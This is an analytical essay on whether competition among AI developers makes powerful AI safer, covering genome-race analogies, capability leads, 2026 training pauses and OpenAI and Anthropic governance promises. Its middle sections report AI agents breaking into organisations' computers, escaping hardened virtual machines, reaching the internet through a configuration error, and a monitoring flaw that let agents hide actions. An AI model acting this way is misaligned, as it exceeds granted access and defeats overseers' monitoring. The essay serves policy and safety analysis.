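The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international consortium, started in 1990. It had little competition until May 1998, when the geneticist Craig Venter announced that his new company, soon to be called Celera, would sequence the human genome sooner and for less money, as Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* recounts. Macmillan's *Why is knowing the sequence of the human genome important?* reports that he planned to do it in three years for $300 million. The public project's eight-year head start gave it very little advantage, because its rival had a new automated sequencing machine and a faster method.

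Venter's method, whole-genome shotgun sequencing, was to break all the DNA into small fragments, read them and use computers to work out how they fitted together. Critics compared this to doing a jigsaw puzzle without the picture on the box and predicted that the data would be full of mistakes. Scientists on the public project said they were not in a race, and that Celera would produce at best a rough draft with many holes.

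A few months later, the public project promised its own "working draft" by the end of 2001, about when Celera expected to finish, and the complete sequence in 2003 instead of 2005, according to The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*. In 1999 it moved the draft's deadline up to spring 2000. Both teams announced their drafts at the White House on 26 June 2000, and the public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003.

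Competition clearly affected these dates, but it wasn't the only cause. The Scientist's *The Long Road to a Complete Human Genome* also credits better technology and a successful pilot phase. The Department of Energy's *Research Goals* mentions that the project revised its first five-year plan in 1993 because it was progressing faster than expected. Celera didn't exist until five years later. The complete sequence came two years earlier than planned, and some of that gain would probably have come without a rival.

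The race also led the public scientists to first produce a draft with gaps, an idea they had dismissed, because their competitor was about to produce one. This did little harm, since they spent the next three years filling the gaps. A developer that released an unfinished AGI to match a rival might not have that long to fix it.

Celera and the public project each had good reason to look for faults in the other's work. According to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, critics of Celera argued that it could not have finished in three years without the public project's data. If they were right, the two sequences were not fully independent, so agreement between them was weaker evidence that both were correct.

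Celera could use that data because the public consortium released its sequences within 24 hours, under an agreement made in Bermuda in 1996. Celera would not work on those terms, and miniPCR's *The Human Genome Project* says this made collaboration impossible. Openness helped Celera catch up, but it also kept Celera from becoming the only source of the human genome, so anyone who disliked the company's terms could use the public sequence.

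This is the strongest support in either case for having several teams, but the second team helped because it had a different purpose. Two companies might both have kept their data private. Someone who wants the same protection for AGI therefore needs to know who owns the teams and what they have promised to share, as well as how many there are.

The genome race was also much safer than a race to AGI would be. Both teams were trying to find the same sequence, and finding it first gave neither team the power to stop the other. They could share the credit, as they did at the White House. Two AGI developers may find it much harder to agree on a tie if each thinks coming second means losing everything.

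### Would a merger speed up the work or slow it down?

Merging AGI projects could speed up development by pooling resources or slow it by removing competition. The Manhattan Project seems to support the idea that pooling speeds up work, because it built a bomb in three and a half years and no country has done it faster since then. In the genome race, the public project moved its deadlines earlier after a competitor appeared, which seems to support the idea that competition does.

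The Manhattan Project is a poor test because it mostly added money and people to a field that had little of either. Its one real merger, with Britain, joined a team short of resources to a country with plenty. That probably helped, but the leading AI companies of 2026 can each afford to compete alone. Britain restarted its own project after the war and, although British scientists had worked inside the Manhattan Project, did not test a bomb until October 1952, seven years after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested one only four years after Hiroshima, so how hard a government pushes may matter more than how much its scientists know at the start.

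The genome case doesn't isolate the effect of competition either, because Celera also brought new machines and a different method. A merged project might have bought the same machines, but it might also have rejected Venter's method, which many experts distrusted. As a separate company, Celera was free to try it.

The Manhattan Project's scientists feared that Germany was also building a bomb. Merging teams within one country therefore may not end the pressure to hurry if the people running the project believe a foreign competitor is close. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their bomb that July. They had started the project because of Germany, but the war with Japan gave them a new reason to finish it.

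## What competition among AI developers has done so far

The longest lead in the AI race since 2023 was held by OpenAI's GPT-4, which stayed ahead for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The American nuclear monopoly, by comparison, lasted four years. The next-longest AI lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. These leads are measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many test results into a single score.

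Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Between then and July 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Some of these changes may have been between models from the same company. For instance, OpenAI's o3-pro comes directly after its o3 on Epoch AI's list of record-setting models.

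### How far apart the developers are

Epoch's scores also allow a rough estimate of the gaps between companies. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a gap of seven points is worth about six months. This table applies that rate to one leading model from each of seven developers, as they stood in June 2026:

| Developer | Model | Released | Score | Time behind GPT-5.5 Pro |
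|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 1 week |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | 6 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | 7 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | 7 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 | 11 months |

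The gaps are less certain than they look. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro (158 to 170) overlaps with its range for Gemini 3.1 Pro (153 to 163). The table also compares models released months apart, so a developer can look half a year behind simply because its next model is not out yet. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, it scored within a point of the best OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time.

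Converting points into months is rough too. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. That is two points a month, but at 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months. If two points a month is the better rate, Google was about three months behind in June and xAI about six.

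Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives similar figures. According to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), he puts the leading American developers a few months apart and the large Chinese ones six to 12 months behind Anthropic. Amodei supports export controls on China, and a lead of that size suits his argument because it is large enough to be worth protecting but could still be lost.

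If these estimates are about right, a leading company has very little time to use for safety. Greenblatt's plan for a company relying on its own lead assumed a lead of two to nine months. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were that far ahead of Google, the third-placed developer, but had almost no lead over each other. Both could have stopped for a few months without falling behind Google, but if only one had stopped, it would have fallen behind the other.

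Open-weight models limit how long a leading developer can keep a capability from the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates that they trailed the leading models by about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For hacking ability, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that measure, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A careful developer that keeps a dangerous system private may therefore have about half a year before anyone can download something similar.

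### What the rankings miss

Public rankings can only include models that outsiders can test. Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's unreleased AI co-mathematician without a score. Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos to find and fix security flaws before its general release, and the effects were visible from outside. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos.

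Amodei later wrote that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and that it probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). Epoch's scores for generally available models put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic in March and April. If Amodei is right, anyone relying on those scores was wrong about which company led. But his claim flatters Anthropic, and OpenAI may also have had unreleased models.

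A government that wants to help the most careful developer stay ahead, or to keep several developers level, has to know who is ahead. Hidden progress also makes restraint harder, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI has taken a small step towards making progress visible. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, it published a measure of how well its base models predict text and how that has changed over time, and suggested using it to track progress.

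A single score also hides differences in what models are good for. Mowshowitz thought GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in early December, was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. He continued to use mostly Claude Opus 5.5.

AI that does AI research could widen the gaps between developers, but there is little public sign of this so far. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that a group that had studied Anthropic's work concluded in early November that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. But the best score on Epoch's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Either the extra speed had not yet reached released models, or the developers sped up together in ways the index does not capture.

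If progress doubled to 28 points a year, a three-month lead would equal seven points instead of 3.5, more than the gap between OpenAI and Google in June. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) argues that picturing one company developing AGI is misleading, even if progress is rapid. The record since GPT-4 fits that view, but people did most of the research for nearly all of that period.

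### Who found the mistakes

People who favor having several teams reach AGI together expect rivals to find faults that a developer has missed. The clearest test of this came in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer a large share of factual questions in some tests. Each company learned from the other's methods, but neither examined the other's unreleased models, where the most serious failures of 2026 occurred.

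In those failures, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into real organisations' computers without permission. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives a dated list of the cases, and readers can infer from it how several of them came to light.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion in July. About a week later, OpenAI announced its AI was responsible. Nine days after that, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August, Meta's Muse was found to have hacked another company during a security test. Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a test, but Google disclosed this in September only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

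A victim noticed the first of these breaches, Anthropic's staff found their company's by going back through old records, and Google made its disclosure after a newspaper asked questions. No rival developer is listed as having spotted a fault. Rivals may still have helped indirectly. Anthropic's review followed OpenAI's announcement so closely that the announcement probably prompted it, though the timing does not prove this.

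When several developers run similar agents, a victim may not know which one to ask to stop. In September, OpenAI said it was investigating incidents from the summer in which agents gathering information from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks. Transluce, an outside evaluation laboratory, had already found uncontrolled activity by AI agents on the websites of two federal departments and several states, according to The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*. Transluce could not trace all of it to OpenAI. It also could not confidently attribute to the company an attempt to hack a Canadian government website later in September, though the attempt resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents.

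The most detailed check took place inside OpenAI, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August to examine how the company monitors its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes their findings, including a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. The researchers also found a way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI had missed these problems, although it had far more staff and a strong reason to look for them.

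OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and let the company remove sensitive details. Outsiders could therefore learn that the monitoring had been weak, but they did not have enough information to judge whether it was still weak.

Competition has limited this kind of checking because AI companies worry that evaluators working inside one company will carry its secrets to another. A single developer would not have that worry, but it would also have fewer reasons to let evaluators in, since nobody could win its customers or staff by being more open. Still, the review at OpenAI shows that an outside team can find serious faults without building a rival AGI. The earlier calculation assumed a similar arrangement, in which five independent teams inspected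 one developer's work.

### Similar companies, similar failures

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had an AI break into someone else's computers within a few months. If each company had independently had a 30% chance of such a breach, the chance of all four having one would have been less than 1%. If each had a 90% chance, it would have been 66%. So either the failures had common causes, or a breach was almost inevitable for anyone doing this sort of work with models this capable. Both explanations weaken the hope that one company's caution will make up for another's carelessness.

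The companies were doing similar things. Google's and Meta's breaches happened during tests of hacking ability, and Anthropic found its cases in the records of evaluation runs. Such tests need a model that is good at breaking into computers and a barrier to keep it away from real ones. Each company appears to have trusted its barrier too much. Meta blamed a configuration error in tests run by Irregular, a security firm. Developers that hire the same testing firm can be exposed to the same error, even if their models are very different.

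The cases cluster in time partly because journalists and companies had a reason to search for others once one was public, so the disclosures came closer together than the breaches did. Google's breaches happened in May, two months before Hugging Face detected its intruder, but became public four months later. The similarity of the failures is better evidence of shared methods than their timing is.

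OpenAI has since found many more cases. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Nobody has published a comparable count for every developer, and a company that searches thoroughly and reports everything will look worse than one that does neither, so these numbers cannot be used to tell which company is most careful.

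### What made companies hurry, and what made them stop

According to the race-to-the-bottom argument, companies will cut safety work when a competitor is close. Some evidence from before 2026 supports this. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. This may be partly true, but some dangerous abilities appear only after weeks of testing.

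In 2026, however, companies also stopped work or withheld models while their rivals were close behind:

| When | What the developer held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic kept Mythos from general release | The model's ability to find security flaws |
| August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face breach, and early signs that its Astra model had reached a critical level of hacking ability |
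| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October | A research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access |
| September | OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
| November | Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training to January at the earliest | According to Amodei, no incident, only a higher standard of safety |

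OpenAI's pauses came after something had gone wrong. The August pause affected reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models the company meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and test their defences. The company admitted that the higher standards caused significant costs and delays. Its expanded monitoring alone adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

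Even so, a second model found a way out in September. Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI fixed the faults they found and barred training systems from the internet. It had stopped in August to repair its defences but had still missed a flaw, so a developer's willingness to pause does not guarantee that it will use the pause well.

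These responses fit Fudenberg and Koh's model better than Tan's. In Tan's model, companies keep racing because they expect the same catastrophe whatever they do. OpenAI's own systems had created the danger it faced, so it could reduce that danger by stopping, whatever Anthropic or Google did. It also faced angry victims and a worried government. A company with equally strong evidence of a more distant danger, such as a misaligned system that behaves well for years, might have found a pause much harder to justify.

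The pauses were also short. At 14 points a year, two weeks of lost progress is about half a point on Epoch's index, and six weeks is about 1.6 points. Those differences are too small to detect in scores with an uncertainty range 12 points wide. But six weeks is nearly as long as the median model has spent in the lead, so Anthropic could lose first place for a while because of its delay.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by postponing pretraining, the stage when a model acquires most of its basic abilities from a huge body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei admitted would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees into safety and security work. That is a larger sacrifice than the delay, because those people would otherwise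 have been making its models more capable.

Tech Trenches, which is sceptical of the announcement, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October that it was delaying a new model's training by more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The disclosure also shows that Anthropic had decided on a delay before Amodei announced one publicly on 30 November.

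Anthropic kept selling new models after Amodei began calling for slower progress. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his first essay on the subject and updated Fable and Mythos in November. It did delay the general release of some newer models until it had better ways to detect misuse, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the delays costly. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra did not slow the company for long either, as it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 3 December.

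### Do good practices spread?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. He founded Anthropic partly because he hoped to start a race to the top, in which companies compete to be safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this is meant to work. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and responsible practices attract talented people. When someone accepts a job because of one of those practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

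Practices could plausibly spread through recruitment, because every developer wants the same small number of researchers, who can choose between employers. But Amodei doesn't say how many practices spread this way, and he is describing his own company's influence. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. This mistake could still improve safety, but the effect would fade if rivals discovered it.

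Access for outside evaluators is a partial test of whether AI developers match a rival's higher standard. METR and Redwood began their pilot inside OpenAI on 21 July, the day OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach and weeks before Amodei's essay. In September Anthropic publicly committed to letting evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI later announced that it would allow some form of this too. Because OpenAI was already trying the practice before Anthropic's commitment, the breach may have done more to spread it than either company's example.

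The response to pauses was mixed too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that at least one competitor, Meta, was speeding up in August while OpenAI was slowing down. When Anthropic announced its delay in November, OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day with similar concerns. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They did not announce a matching delay. In Gan's model, two developers cut their capability spending only partly when a third slowed down alone, and this one exchange is not evidence of a stronger response.

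Anthropic also announced a rule in November that would be a better test of whether competition creates a race to the top. For 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The delay directly gives up some of the benefit of AI-automated research, and a competitor could copy the rule knowing what it would give up. If others do, that will be some of the best evidence yet for a race to the top. However, Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, so outsiders would need to check how it uses the exemption.

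Amodei writes that a leading company can pull others more strongly towards higher standards, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic draws competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safer, and he thinks its safety standards are still far too low to make that worthwhile. Whether Anthropic's presence reduces the overall risk depends on which effect is larger. If it makes each developer 20% less likely to cause a disaster but brings AGI a year closer, someone who thinks a year of preparation would halve the risk should wish Anthropic had stayed out.

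Amodei says in a footnote that a race to the top works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead. This weakens the argument that a moral developer has to win. A careful company in second place could still publish its methods, recruit on its reputation and embarrass the leader. It would have less influence than if it led, but it would also do less to speed up the race to AGI.

### The missing comparison

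Nobody can compare these events with a world that had only one developer. The closest case is the year when GPT-4 led, but OpenAI's competitors were working hard to catch up. OpenAI's systems were also too weak to restrain anyone or do much AI research, so that year provides almost no evidence about how a developer would use a long lead close to AGI.

A lone developer might have had fewer breaches in 2026 because one company would have been running risky tests instead of four. It could also have paused for six weeks, or six months, without losing customers to a rival. But it would not have had a rival's breach as a reason to review 141,000 old test runs, and the public would have had no other company's admissions to compare with its silence. Any estimate of how many breaches it would have avoided or left undiscovered is a guess.

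No one can separate the effects of competition from those of other changes in the same period. Between 2023 and 2026, developers' leads over one another shrank, but models also became far more capable, and a weak model cannot hack a company however carelessly its developer tests it. Some apparent effects of racing would probably have occurred even if a single developer had reached the same capabilities more slowly.

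These errors were all reversible. Victims could close the security hole, change their passwords and complain, and the developer could stop the model. In the earlier calculation, having several teams works best when errors are like these, but some of these breaches still stayed hidden for months. No AI developer has yet made an irreversible error that would show how its rivals respond.

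## Whether a moral developer can be identified and kept moral

Anyone who wants the most careful developer to win has to identify it, and the events of 2026 make that harder. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had published safety policies, yet an AI from each company broke into someone else's computers.

Calling a developer moral implies that it has good aims, knows how to make AI safe, can resist pressure from investors and governments, and will give power back after it wins. In one of the opening examples, a supporter needed to be more than 75% sure that the leader was moral. If the four qualities were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of more than about 93% to meet that threshold. They are probably related, since well-intentioned organisations may attract people who are good at safety, but a developer can still have three and lack the fourth.

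### Why outsiders struggle to check

A company's aims depend on who controls it, and control can change through a sale, a resignation or a boardroom fight. Even close colleagues may be unsure of each other's aims. In September 2017, nearly two years after OpenAI's launch, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever emailed Sam Altman to ask whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal dispute with Musk, in a collection titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

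Developers can also misjudge their own competence. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an AI, by the end of August. Six months later, Brockman wrote that OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Neither prediction came true. Anthropic (2026), in a post explaining changes to its safety policy, admits that when its models came close to the danger levels it had set in advance, its tests could not show whether they had crossed them. It supported a long laboratory trial to measure biological risk, but stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

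A company can show that it resists commercial pressure only by giving something up. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. This counts in OpenAI's favour if safety was the real reason, though companies postpone share sales for many reasons. Resistance to political pressure is even harder to observe, because a government can threaten a company in private and the company can give in without telling anyone.

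No developer has had the power that a winner would have, so none has had the chance to give it up. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive writes that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions about AI by themselves. He doesn't say which decisions OpenAI would hand over, or to whom.

A developer's claim to be careful is weak evidence because careless developers also have reason to make it. The claim attracts staff and customers and may persuade regulators to be lenient. If 30% of developers are careful, and 90% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones say they are, the claim raises the probability that a developer is careful from 30% to only about 33%. A costly act is stronger evidence. If 60% of careful developers but only 10% of careless ones would give up six months of sales for safety, doing so raises the probability from 30% to 72%.

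OpenAI's founders knew that a good reputation was useful. In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." To keep it, he thought OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety, both of which would be costly. He also thought OpenAI should "be perceived as" an organisation that helped other researchers.

### The founders' argument about control

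By the summer of 2017 the founders had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise the billions of dollars AGI would require. Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares, according to a message from Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between. He also wanted to be chief executive and to appoint four directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly and he would have about 25% of the influence once the board had 16 members.

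Brockman and Sutskever wrote that Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but had shown during the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. They did not accuse him of lying, but worried that he would keep that control as AGI came nearer, "despite current intent to the contrary". Trusting any developer because of its present intentions carries the same risk, since those intentions may be sincere and still change when the developer is about to win.

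They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their decisions and was why they had not objected earlier to the terms on control. They gave Altman credit for standing his ground, but said they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive. Musk ended the discussions nine minutes after Sutskever sent the email.

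OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and most of them make Musk look worse than Altman. But the doubts about Altman are informative because they come from two people who worked closely with him and wanted to keep doing so.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

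If OpenAI kept this promise, the race would end with the companies' efforts combined behind one careful leader. But the Charter lets OpenAI decide whether a rival's values are good enough and how close the rival is to AGI. It also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that safety work and advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. A company following both commitments would try to lead until it decided that a rival with good enough values had beaten it.

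The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in 2026, but its standing is unclear. Altman doesn't mention it in the principles he published that April. He says there only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named Altman's five principles as its guide. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but his statement doesn't explain why it omits the promise to step aside, the Charter's most demanding.

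The trigger has also become harder to apply. In September 2026, Brockman said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI with GPT-6 Astra, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. If he was right, a rival a few months behind would also have had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI could reply that the rival had not got there first. An earlier contract with Microsoft called for an independent panel to declare when AGI had arrived, but the two companies dropped it in April 2026, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026).

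### The board crisis and the restructuring

OpenAI's founders originally relied on a nonprofit board to restrain the company. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the company to get the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board exercised its greatest power by firing Altman. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that he was back within days and that a new board replaced the one that had fired him. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. Former directors testified about their decision at a trial in 2026, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. Whether or not they were right to fire him, their legal authority was not enough to keep him out once the staff were ready to leave.

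Investors then pushed OpenAI to change its structure. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* explains that the $6.6 billion they invested in late 2024 would become debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary business with no cap on profits. In October 2025 OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed the change. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of a new public benefit corporation. The law requires such a corporation to consider society's interests as well as its shareholders', but lets its board decide how much weight to give each.

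In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI described its profit cap as a safeguard because it reduced the company's incentive to pursue unlimited profit and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. It named the Charter's promise to assist other organisations as another safeguard. By mid-2026 the cap was gone, and the promise was missing from the principles that OpenAI said guided its work.

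Critics have also focused on the nonprofit's mission statement. Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's tax filings in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* and found that the nonprofit cut nearly all of the statement in 2024, including any mention of safety. This is weaker evidence than the loss of the profit cap, because Altman's principles still call for safe systems.

*Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers maintain its mission has not changed and the nonprofit's board still runs it. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company, and one said it had created value for the nonprofit. Musk lost the case in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI broke a promise to remain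 a charity.

The Foundation's control depends on directors who can put its mission ahead of the company's profits. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The agreement with California required the Foundation to add a director who was not on that board, and in September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, whose account of how people might gradually lose control of AI is discussed above. The critics call this the bare minimum, but the appointment put someone who has long worried about AI in a position to object.

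### Anthropic's reasons for racing

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They justified joining the race much as Altman had justified starting OpenAI, by arguing that other people would build powerful AI anyway, so careful people should be among those building it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly argues for staying in the race because, if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

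This argument has helped create several of the companies now racing. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. Musk started xAI in 2023, after breaking with OpenAI. Each new company could claim to be an improvement on the last, but it also added a competitor.

Anthropic tried to make its care verifiable through its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind. Other companies soon adopted similar frameworks, which Anthropic counts as a success for the race to the top.

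In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Its main explanation was that the danger depends on what all developers do, so a pause by one could leave the world less safe. It also cited three practical problems: tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in regulation, and a company could not achieve the strongest protections alone. For example, a RAND report had found that security able to stop the top-priority attacks of the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

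In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which Anthropic admitted high risk would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse.

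How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the pledge had been. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. At first it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach a dangerous threshold. Many readers still believed that Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what others did, and Anthropic did not correct them. Commenters on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* still disagree about what the original wording meant.

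Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. The old policy also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a costly pause. They prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do to a promise it would probably have broken. But they add that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone.

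### The same standard for both companies

Both companies made a promise that would have slowed them down or taken them out of the race, and both weakened it as the race became closer:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Original promise | Stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and help it | Pause training if safety measures fall behind |
| Weakness in the promise | OpenAI decides which projects qualify | Anthropic could lower its protections if a competitor lacked them |
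| What changed in 2026 | New principles leave the promise out, though the Charter remains online | A new policy removes the pledge |
| Public explanation | None in the new principles | A detailed one |
| What remains | An expectation of working with others at times | A promise to delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead |

Anthropic was more open about its change, but openness does not replace the safeguard it dropped. OpenAI never formally withdrew its promise, so outsiders are less sure what it would do. Both companies also made costly pauses in 2026 that their written policies did not clearly require, so those policies may understate how careful the companies are when they see a danger.

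Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A single winner would not have this excuse. A company that breaks a promise under pressure from rivals might have kept it without them, so breaking it is only modest evidence of how the company would behave after winning, though better evidence of how it would behave during the race.

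The case for a single winner assumes that a careful leader would use its lead to work on safety. Anthropic's remaining promise, in the July 2026 version of the policy, is to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, AI that can fully replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic may rarely have clear evidence about its competitors, because leads are measured in weeks and rivals keep their best models private. If it did, it alone would judge whether its safety argument was strong enough.

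### What could hold a winner to its word

Ownership is the most familiar restraint on a company's leaders. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees meant to protect its public mission. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' AI is dangerous anyway, which is the excuse a company in a race is most likely to use, the board and the Trust must both approve the decision.

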